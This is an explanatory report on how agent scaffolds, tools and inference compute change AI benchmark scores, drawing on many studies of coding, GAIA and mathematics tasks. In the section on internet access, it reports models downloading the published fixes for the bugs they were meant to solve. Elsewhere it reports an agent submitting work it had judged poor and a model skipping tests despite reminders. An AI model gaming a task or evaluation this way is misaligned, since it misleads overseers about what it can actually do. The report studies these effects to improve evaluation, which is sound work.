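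Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when an evaluator cuts a long run short, not the best an agent could do with a small budget. An agent that finishes an essential part of its work near the end of a run will look useless at every smaller budget, and Greenblatt gives GPT-5 as an example. Ord accepted this point. Greenblatt's charts use invented data, so neither side has yet measured the curve they disagree about. To measure it, an evaluator would have to run the agent separately at each budget and try to get the most out of it each time.

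## How much scaffolds and tools add to the same model

Changing the scaffold around a model can raise its score by more than 40 percentage points or make no measurable difference. Much of this range comes from which setups researchers compared. An agent with tools will beat a chatbot without them on almost any practical task, but two well-made agents that run the same model often score within a few points of each other.

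### One task in two scaffolds

Suppose a user gives an agent a spreadsheet of twelve lighthouses and asks when the tallest one still in use was first lit. The answer should be just a year. The task is invented, but the two scaffolds below follow designs in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026).

The simplest scaffold is a loop known as ReAct:

1. The program sends the model the question and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a Python interpreter.
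2. The model writes a request to open the spreadsheet. The program carries out the request and adds the table to the conversation.
3. The model reads the whole conversation again, picks the tallest lighthouse and asks to look it up. The program fetches the page and adds its text.
4. The model finds a date, 1874, and submits it. The program ends the loop.

The model chose every step, but it could act only because the program carried out its requests, kept the record and returned the results. In this run the model did not check whether the lighthouse was still in use, and nothing in the loop would catch the omission.

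The second scaffold uses the same model in three roles, with different instructions for each:

1. The planner has no tools and may not answer the question. It writes a short plan: open the spreadsheet, sort by height, check which lighthouses are in use, find the date, answer with a year only.
2. The actor follows the plan with the tools. It learns that the tallest lighthouse closed in 1998, moves on to the next one and submits "It was first lit in 1902".
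3. The rater compares the answer with the question and rejects it, because the question asked for just a year.
4. The planner revises the plan, the actor submits "1902", and the rater accepts it.

Both runs use the same weights, but the second program made the model write down the conditions before starting and review its answer before finishing. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the rater is the same model and may accept a wrong date that the actor accepted. Starace's third scaffold, planner-then-executor, keeps the plan but drops the review.

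Other scaffolds review actions before carrying them out. In METR's Triframe, one call to the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations to the model, managing its context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking results. Two scaffolds can differ in all six, so comparing whole scaffolds rarely shows which difference mattered.

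### Planning and review on general questions

Starace ran the three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The experiment used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each. Starace published the hypotheses in advance. The largest gap between scaffolds was on Level 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with a planner, actor and rater.

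That 28-point gap leaves out some faulty runs. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. This spoiled 314 runs, all using Anthropic models in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. That may be too optimistic, because the error occurred in runs where the program had already removed earlier material from the conversation. Those were probably long runs on hard questions, so the true gap may well lie between 14 and 28 points.

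The scaffolds also had different tools, which is a more serious problem. The simple loop had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page. The other two had a search tool, usually the one built into the model provider's own service, and a text editor. Only the two structured scaffolds had the same tools, so only they allow a clean comparison. These Level 2 scores follow from Starace's counts, without the faulty runs:

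| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | −4 |

The choice between the two structured scaffolds hardly mattered for Opus. Both start with a plan and have the search tool, so the 28 points could come from planning, better tools or both.

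Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, then rejected the prediction largely because Opus had the widest gap on Level 2. With equal tools, Opus has the smallest gap and Haiku, the weakest model, has the largest, which seems to weaken the case for rejecting the prediction. However, this comparison involves only one pair of scaffolds, and Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit a simple trend.

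The structured scaffolds beat the simple loop without using more computation. On Level 2, the simple loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 with the rater and 6 with planner-then-executor, and wrote more text. Some of the extra calls probably came from the browser, which needs several steps to do what a search tool does in one. After a tool error, agents reached a correct answer 38% of the time in the simple loop, 57% with the rater and 51% with planner-then-executor.

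Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to save money, although the published plan had called for leaving it on. A model that reasons before it acts may plan without being told to, so a separate planner would probably add less to the same models with reasoning on, which is how most people use them.

### Commercial scaffolds on long tasks

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial scaffolds for programming. Because both companies have put a lot of work into them, some readers of METR's time horizons suspected that METR's plain scaffolds made models look weaker than they are. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

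METR checked whether the differences could be due to chance with a bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

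The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. In one run, Opus in Claude Code found at the last step of its to-do list that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, Opus several times used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. Both products are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, but nobody does this in METR's tasks.

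METR's test was also a hard one for the products because it compared each with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds for its model. Earlier measurements had suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR's connections to the products were also rough, and it thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could improve them moderately. It didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to have been the problem, because raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

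### The same score at a hundredth of the price

Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both, for 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most comparisons are between a scaffold specialised for the benchmark and one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch cuts costs as much as roughly two years of progress.

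Their finding that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models also depends on controlling for the price of each run, which makes an expensive scaffold look weak even if its answers are just as good. The result is about value for money, and it doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models to what an agent can do regardless of cost.

These results are all relative to one baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. They also warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that Claude Opus did the analysis under the researchers' direction.

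The effect of switching scaffolds varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold in which the model debugs its own code consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, moving to a specialist research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds, compared with 50% if the order were random.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found that general scaffolds differed much more in token use than in accuracy. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It took only about 1.2 times as many turns, so nearly all of the difference was in tokens per turn. However, the scaffolds count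 tokens differently, which may exaggerate the gap.

The difference in cost between established scaffolds can be small, depending on the model. Liu and Han (2026) used providers' price lists to calculate the cost of running five models in three programming scaffolds in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in accuracy.

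A scaffold with longer instructions can use fewer tokens overall. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, sends 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step also resends a growing history, so mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, used the most tokens.

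### Repairing code and writing it from scratch

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. The best and worst scaffolds were 19.4 points apart when running the same model, and the best and worst Claude models were 22.8 points apart when using the same scaffold. Because each gap compares only the best and worst results, one poor scaffold or one old model can determine its size. The teams that enter the leaderboard also choose their own settings, so the similar gaps are not strong evidence that the scaffold matters almost as much as the model.

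The leaderboard suggests that elaborate scaffolds help stronger models less on this kind of task. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the drop. OpenHands closed 29% of the gap between mini-SWE-agent's score and a perfect score with the older model and 16% with the newer one.

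In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, all open-weight, in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on three benchmarks, for a total of 60 combinations. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode added little to the oldest reasoning model, more to the models in the middle and only 0.6 points, or two tasks, to the newest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use a complex scaffold and a very strong one doesn't need it.

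The pattern changed on more open-ended work, where the more elaborate scaffold, OpenCode, helped stronger models more than weaker ones. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch, and only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently did better in OpenCode. In GitTaskBench, an agent must complete a practical task using a code repository, and the advantage appeared in somewhat earlier models in each family.

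Hu and colleagues think this is because repair tasks follow a fairly fixed routine and often involve only a few functions, while a new program can run to tens of thousands of lines. Repair tasks have also had much more attention, so developers may have trained recent models on them, and those models would then need less help. The evidence is limited because the study used only 70 tasks from ProgramBench and 54 from GitTaskBench, and ran every model with reasoning switched off.

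#### Which parts helped

Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Qwen3.7-Max started at 42.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 45.1.

| Added part | Change in score, Qwen | Change in score, DeepSeek | Change in tokens read (Qwen, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points | +8%, +19% |
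| Subagents for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7%, −10% |
| Compression of old context | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54%, −77% |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16%, +7% |

A subagent is a separate run of the model with a fresh history and a narrow job. The useful subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the work before submission. A more general set of subagents, with jobs such as design and testing, lowered the scores. A planning list and a library of written advice helped a little.

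Unlike the other parts, compression saves money but lowers accuracy. Hu and colleagues think it removed details that the agent needed later. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compression on, so they may have lost some accuracy by stopping too soon.

With all the parts together, the agents made many more tool calls but read only slightly more text, so the gain seems to come mostly from how they worked rather than from extra computation. For example, when Qwen had to rebuild jq, a program for processing data, it ran the original 133 times in the minimal scaffold and passed 25% of the tests. In the full scaffold it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, it ran the original only three times before it started to write in the minimal scaffold, and passed 62% of the tests. In the full scaffold it ran the original 45 times before writing and passed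 75%. Hu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the two kinds of mistake, so the gains are larger than average.

The complete products did slightly better still. Claude Code beat the minimal scaffold by 9.5 points with Qwen and 7.6 with DeepSeek, so a few components accounted for about four-fifths of its advantage.

### Differences that appear without any change

An agent can score differently when it repeats the same tasks with the same model and scaffold. Liu and Han tested this with seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat run changed a median of 13% of outcomes, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

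Four of the models also ran on about 450 easier tasks, which allow a more precise estimate. On these tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds. No scaffold was consistently the best. Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds, but this wasn't statistically significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons.

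They also found larger effects. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Noise can easily look like a scaffold effect in small studies. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so their largest gap, 8 points, could be due to chance. OpenCode's lead with the Qwen models narrowed from 18 tasks to 8 out of 300, but that change is also less certain than it looks.

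*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models, even where no scaffold is better overall. Liu and Han found the reverse on code repair, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also reports that how much the scaffold matters depends on the benchmark.

### Baselines, tuning and unequal limits

The studies also disagree because they compare different kinds of scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.5% of the explained variation in its results to the scaffold and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability, but both its scaffolds were plain loops. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares four working agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and finds that average scores vary 5.2 times as much across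 models as across scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialist scaffolds with one generalist scaffold, and found larger scaffold effects.

A baseline can also be weak because the scaffold was badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The 54-point difference affects anyone who uses the minimal connection, but it is weak evidence of how much a good scaffold can add to a model.

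#### Fitting a scaffold to a test

Developers often improve a scaffold by studying its failures on a benchmark and changing the prompts, time limits or tools. Only some of these changes also help on other tasks. Hu and colleagues' best subagents, for example, compare the new program's output with the original's, which helps only when there is an original to copy.

Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, can depend strongly on which model is paired with which scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 39 corrected tasks in several scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold specific to the benchmark, and 95% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code. More than half of the failures in CORE-Agent came from calculating the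 wrong quantity, while those in OpenCode, another scaffold, came mostly from time limits and missing software.

Nadgir and colleagues also checked whether high scores carried over to 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original benchmark didn't cover. GPT-5.4 still scored 89% in Codex, so its advantage in that scaffold doesn't seem to come from narrow tuning.

#### Limits that favour one scaffold

The same limit can affect scaffolds differently. Hu and colleagues capped the number of steps, but Qwen3.7-Max made about two tool calls per step in OpenCode and one in mini-SWE-agent, so the cap allowed more tool calls in OpenCode, although the average run stayed well below it. Vats and Golev gave all three of their scaffolds a 15-minute time limit. They also stopped two of them after 40 turns, but couldn't set a turn limit for OpenCode.

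The poor result for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode seems to come partly from a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached Claude Code's limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, so 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase falls just short of statistical significance, but if it is real, raising the limit closes part of the gap.

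Internet access can distort a comparison much more. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could browse the web, and in 71% of their attempts, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. If they had kept those runs, a web tool would have appeared to make the models much better at repairing software.

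## Whether better models make the gains unnecessary

Many engineers expect every useful scaffold to become obsolete, because developers will train the next model to do without the scaffold what the previous model did with it. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that almost all the code teams write for planning loops, retry rules and memory management in their agents is "going to dissolve into the next generation of models".

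*The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* links the idea to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computation eventually beat hand-coded human knowledge. Its examples include Manus, which rewrote its agent's scaffold five times in six months, and Vercel, which removed 80% of its agent's tools and got faster answers in fewer steps. These cases show that scaffold designs go out of date quickly, but neither company stopped using scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models might build whatever tools they need on the spot, but think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more important.

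### From a prompt to a trained habit

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case of a gain that moved into the model. It began as a prompting method. *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training* describes how engineers then wrote scaffolds that directed the reasoning from outside the model. Later, step-by-step reasoning became part of training.

Users still pay for the computation a model uses to reason. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), Noam Brown of OpenAI recalls that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny. The prompt no longer adds a gain, but the gain from extra computation at inference has grown.

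Further training may not remove the need for extra run-time compute. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Such increases were practical at first because developers started from very little. Ord expects them to become impractical soon, so that most further gains from this kind of training will need longer reasoning. AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large token budgets also suggests that extra run-time compute will remain useful.

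*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), however, finds that as a model learns a task, its reasoning gets longer, peaks, and then gets shorter. Some inference gains may therefore be temporary on familiar tasks, though people keep finding harder ones that need long reasoning.

### A model trained on its own scaffolded runs

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a model can learn to do in one call what a scaffold does by calling it many times. They ran a model in a scaffold, recorded the calls and answers, and trained a new model of the same size to write out such a record in one go. If the new model (which they call the student) matches the scaffolded system (the teacher), the scaffold is no longer needed.

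Most of their experiments used tiny networks with about 680,000 parameters. One task was to write valid strings of nested brackets, and another was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. They used two search scaffolds:

- In the backtracking scaffold, a checker estimated after each step how likely the model was to finish correctly, and the program often took back steps that lowered the odds.
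- In the A\* scaffold, named after a standard search algorithm, the program kept a queue of positions and always explored the most promising one. The model only chose which two moves to consider from there.

With A\*, the teacher solved 98% to 99% of the Sokoban puzzles. Students that started from the trained base model did about as well as that model alone, and students trained from scratch on the records did worse. Twenty times more records barely helped, and neither longer training nor a different mix of puzzles closed the gap.

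Gai and colleagues then moved to competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their scaffold had the model write several solutions independently, read them in groups, and write a new solution from each group until only one was left. In the largest version, every new solution drew on four earlier ones, over three rounds, which took

$$4^3 + 4^2 + 4 + 1 = 85$$

calls to the model. This scaffold reached 43.6%, compared with about 31% for the model alone. The students levelled off near 36%, so they recovered roughly two-fifths of the gain. They did well at imitating small versions of the scaffold, but adding more calls kept improving the teacher and not the students.

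#### What closed the gap

In mathematics, a student with 4 billion parameters beat the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, while adjusting more of the smaller model's weights added only 2.2 points. The larger model was presumably better at mathematics to begin with, so this result doesn't prove that it learned the scaffold's whole procedure. The Sokoban results are easier to interpret because every student learned from scratch. The gap to the A\* teacher shrank from 65 points to 13 with larger students, and the largest students beat the backtracking teacher.

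A longer chain of thought, meaning more written working before the answer, also helped. In a separate experiment, Gai and colleagues trained small models to simplify arithmetic expressions with 20 operations and varied how many of the steps each model learned to write down. The scaffold took 16 candidates from the model at each step and checked them against the correct one. Without the scaffold, accuracy jumped when the models went from writing 18 steps to writing 19, and it then matched the accuracy achieved with the scaffold. The models could do without the scaffold once they wrote out nearly the whole calculation, so the computation was still necessary here too.

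Gai and colleagues also report that a student can match a simpler scaffold, which deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker finds a mistake. The evidence for this is weaker. On familiar kinds of bracket strings, the base model already scored 94.7% without the scaffold, so the student had little to learn. On unfamiliar kinds, the best student scored 68%, compared with 65% for the base model and 87% for the scaffold with a perfect checker.

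#### The argument from graph search

The theoretical part of the paper explains why training on more records might never be enough. Suppose a table lists every direct flight between a set of airports, and the question is whether a traveller can get from Oslo to Lima with any number of changes. Looking up one flight is trivial. A scaffold can answer the whole question with nothing but such look-ups:

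1. It starts a list of reachable airports that contains only Oslo.
2. For each newly listed airport, it asks the model which unlisted airports have a direct flight from there, and adds them.
3. It repeats this until nothing new turns up, then checks whether Lima is on the list.

With $N$ airports this takes at most $N^2$ look-ups, or 10,000 for 100 airports. The program does all the remembering.

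A model that answers in one pass has to fit the whole search into a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a network can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which contains the problems solvable by certain circuits whose depth stays the same however large the input gets. The flight problem is one of the hardest in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$, which contains the problems a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed lucky guesses. If some problem in $\mathsf{NL}$ lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, no network of this kind can solve the flight problem for every possible table. Most complexity theorists believe such a problem exists, but nobody has proved it.

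A short chain of thought doesn't get around the limit. If the input has length $n$ and the model may write $c\log_2 n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, the number of possible chains is

$$V^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 V}$$

The number of possible chains grows slowly enough for a circuit to check them all in parallel with only two extra layers. The proof fails for much longer chains, and earlier theoretical work had already shown that such chains let a model compute more.

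The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on frontier models. For an input of a million symbols, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, while reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens. Models with tools can also write a search program and run it. The theorem covers the hardest cases as inputs grow without limit, so it gives no ceiling for inputs of any particular size. The experiments are also limited, because the students learned only by imitation and the mathematics teacher had its reasoning mode switched off.

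The closest thing to a test on a strong model used QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to prove Olympiad theorems. Its makers' scaffold raised its score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. Gai and colleagues tried smaller scaffolds and found no clear gain with five to seven calls, but a clear one with 40. A record of those 40 calls would be about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window, so they didn't train a student model on it. Good training may therefore make small scaffolds unnecessary while large ones still help.

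### When training does absorb the scaffold

Ye, Lu and colleagues had much more success in *Harness-Zero* (2026). They used an automated search to build specialised scaffolds for editing spreadsheets, operating several apps, and working out which chemicals would produce a given molecule. They then had Qwen3.5-9B attempt training tasks in a minimal scaffold with only a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, reviewed each step before it ran, using the rules of the specialised scaffold. For example, if the smaller model tried to finish without checking its work, the reviewer could substitute code that did the check. Finally, they trained the smaller model on the corrected runs and removed the reviewer.

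| Tasks | Untrained model, minimal scaffold | Untrained model, specialised scaffold | Trained model, minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Several apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model also read 27% to 87% fewer tokens per task than the untrained model did in the specialised scaffolds, so training reduced run-time compute. The trained model fell short in chemistry, where the scaffold had supplied knowledge of reactions and a program for checking molecules. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is easier to teach a model working procedures through training than deep knowledge of a field.

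These results conflict less with those of Gai and colleagues than they first appear to. When Ye and colleagues trained the chemistry model on its own runs in the specialised scaffold, its score stayed at 12%. Training it on runs by GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal scaffold didn't help either. The improvement came from having a stronger model, given the scaffold's rules, correct the weaker model's steps. The trained model could also still take many steps with a command line, whereas Gai and colleagues' student models had to write everything in one pass.

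Ye and colleagues also put two much stronger models in the same specialised scaffolds. The average gain was 18 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, 14 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing on spreadsheets and apps, where it already scored 83% and 96% in the minimal scaffold, but 16 points in chemistry. The search had tailored the scaffolds to the smallest model, so others might have suited GPT-5.6 Sol better. Hu and colleagues also found no single answer to whether stronger models gain less, as did Starace.

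### Five scaffolds on small local models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, looked at models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. They ran four of them, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, in five scaffolds on 18 tasks, and scored only the files that each run left behind. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, had the highest average at every size. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

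| Model size (parameters) | Mingbird | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.15 |

The table supports opposite conclusions. Mingbird's lead over its best rival falls from 0.48 to 0.08, which suggests that better models need less help. But the gap between the best and worst scaffolds grows from 0.65 to 0.82. Wang and Huang argue that their data can't settle the trend. The gap stays wide because one rival did badly at most sizes, where the models often broke its required reply format. Mingbird's lead has little room to grow at the largest size because its score is already nearly perfect. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also belongs to a different family from the rest.

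The reason for the smallest model's gains is clearer. On one task in pi, a rival scaffold, it tried to list a directory 274 times and got the same error each time, until the messages filled its context window. Mingbird blocked the repeated request and cleared out old context, and the model finished the task. Switching off one of Mingbird's rules against repetition lowered the smallest model's average by 0.41. Results at that size vary a lot between reruns, but on eight of the 18 tasks the model produced a required file only with the rule on, and the reverse never happened. The largest of the four models produced at least some of the required files on every task in pi, so better models will probably not need protection against this kind of failure.

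### Training the model and the scaffold together

Developers can also improve the scaffold and train the model to use it together. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes alternating between improving the scaffold with the model fixed and training the model with the scaffold fixed. A better scaffold produces cleaner runs to train on, and as the model improves, scaffold problems that the model's mistakes had hidden become visible.

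Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, measured what this does to the gain from a scaffold. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software while GPT-5.6 Sol kept revising its tools and hooks, which are automatic messages that respond to what the agent does. They then tested that model, and one trained in a plain scaffold, both with and without the final tools and hooks. Averaging their three benchmarks gives:

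| Model | Plain scaffold | With the final tools and hooks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the plain scaffold | 38.3% | 41.5% | 3.2 points |
| Trained with the changing tools and hooks | 39.1% | 44.9% | 5.7 points |

Joint training nearly doubled the gain from the scaffold but had little effect on how well the model worked without it. This suggests that a better model can increase the gain from a scaffold if its developer trains it for that scaffold.

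Some of the help did end up in the weights. During training, both models had received written advice about when and why a repair strategy works. Tang and colleagues removed the advice before testing, and the model trained in the plain scaffold still scored 3 points higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Hints that contained the code changes led to more successes in training but a worse model afterwards, apparently because the model had not had to find and fix the fault itself.

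As training went on, however, the model ran fewer tests before submitting its repairs, despite reminders. GPT-5.6 Sol then changed the submission tool to run the tests automatically. The scaffold took over a job from the model, which is the opposite of what the theory of dissolving scaffolds predicts. The study covers one small model, and Tang and colleagues trained each version only once.

#### Dependence on one developer's scaffold

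Joint training with a single scaffold can make a model less useful in others. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model moved to a new scaffold may get the format for tool calls wrong, lose track of the task when the history arrives in a different order, or plan badly without a program that controls when it reflects or stops. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two to each other, which would give the company an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy. Their data can't show whether this already happens.

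Other studies suggest that the dependence is only partial. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a scaffold developed automatically with GPT-5.4 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to 73.8%, from 70.0% with only a command line. In *Harness-S* (2026), a model developed jointly with its scaffold still outperformed differently trained models in Claude Code and OpenClaw, though it scored lower there than in its own scaffold.

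Training in several scaffolds is the obvious remedy, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a developer using many small, interchangeable ones. But *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) finds modest gains in the scaffolds used for training and no significant improvement in one the model hadn't seen.

### Two ways of producing new mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This is good evidence that a strong model can do much of the planning, criticism and retrying for which research mathematics had seemed to need a scaffold.

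A single prompt can start a very long run, so getting a result from one prompt doesn't show that the model needed little computation. The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems. That is impressive across thousands of problems, but we don't know whether a scaffold would have solved more of the rest.

In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction about how often, and by how much, unique factorisation fails in certain number systems. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), reports that two multi-agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, produced the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Gai and colleagues describe an earlier system, Aletheia, as a fairly simple loop that keeps a set of candidate solutions,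 expands them and discards those that fail a check.

杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that a week earlier Google had posted six papers that Cogentic produced from the problem statements alone. One gives a theoretically faster method for factoring large numbers that doesn't rely on unproved assumptions. Here the scaffold replaced a mathematician's guidance, though Gemini 4 might have managed some of these proofs from a single prompt. OpenAI and Google used different models on different problems, so we can't tell from their successes how much the teams of agents added.

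## Who can obtain the gains

Google and OpenAI own frontier models and enormous computing power, so their results in mathematics are a poor guide to what anyone else could do. Many non-model gains are available much more widely, except those that depend on restricted assets. Anyone can pay for extra tokens or copy a published scaffold, and this can bring a weak model up to the level that a stronger one reaches without help. But the owner of the stronger model can do the same, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily shrink.

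### Users of weaker models

Goemans and colleagues argue that extra inference narrows the gap between frontier models and the rest, and one of their two examples is a small Qwen model that performed on a par with o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, achieved this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It has 4 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary graphics card. For each question, their scaffold works as follows:

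1. The model writes 16 separate solutions.
2. The program forms 16 random groups of four solutions. A solution can appear in several groups.
3. The model reads each group and writes an improved solution, which gives 16 new ones.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has ten rounds of solutions, then picks one at random from the last round.

The model writes 160 solutions per question, each up to 8,192 tokens long, so one question can take 1.3 million tokens. Nothing outside the model checks the answers. The method can still work because a solution with a wrong answer may contain a useful step. In one example, the model had to add up the divisors of 362,880 that end in 1. Only one of four solutions included the fact that no even number ends in 1, and the model used this in the combined solution to shorten the search.

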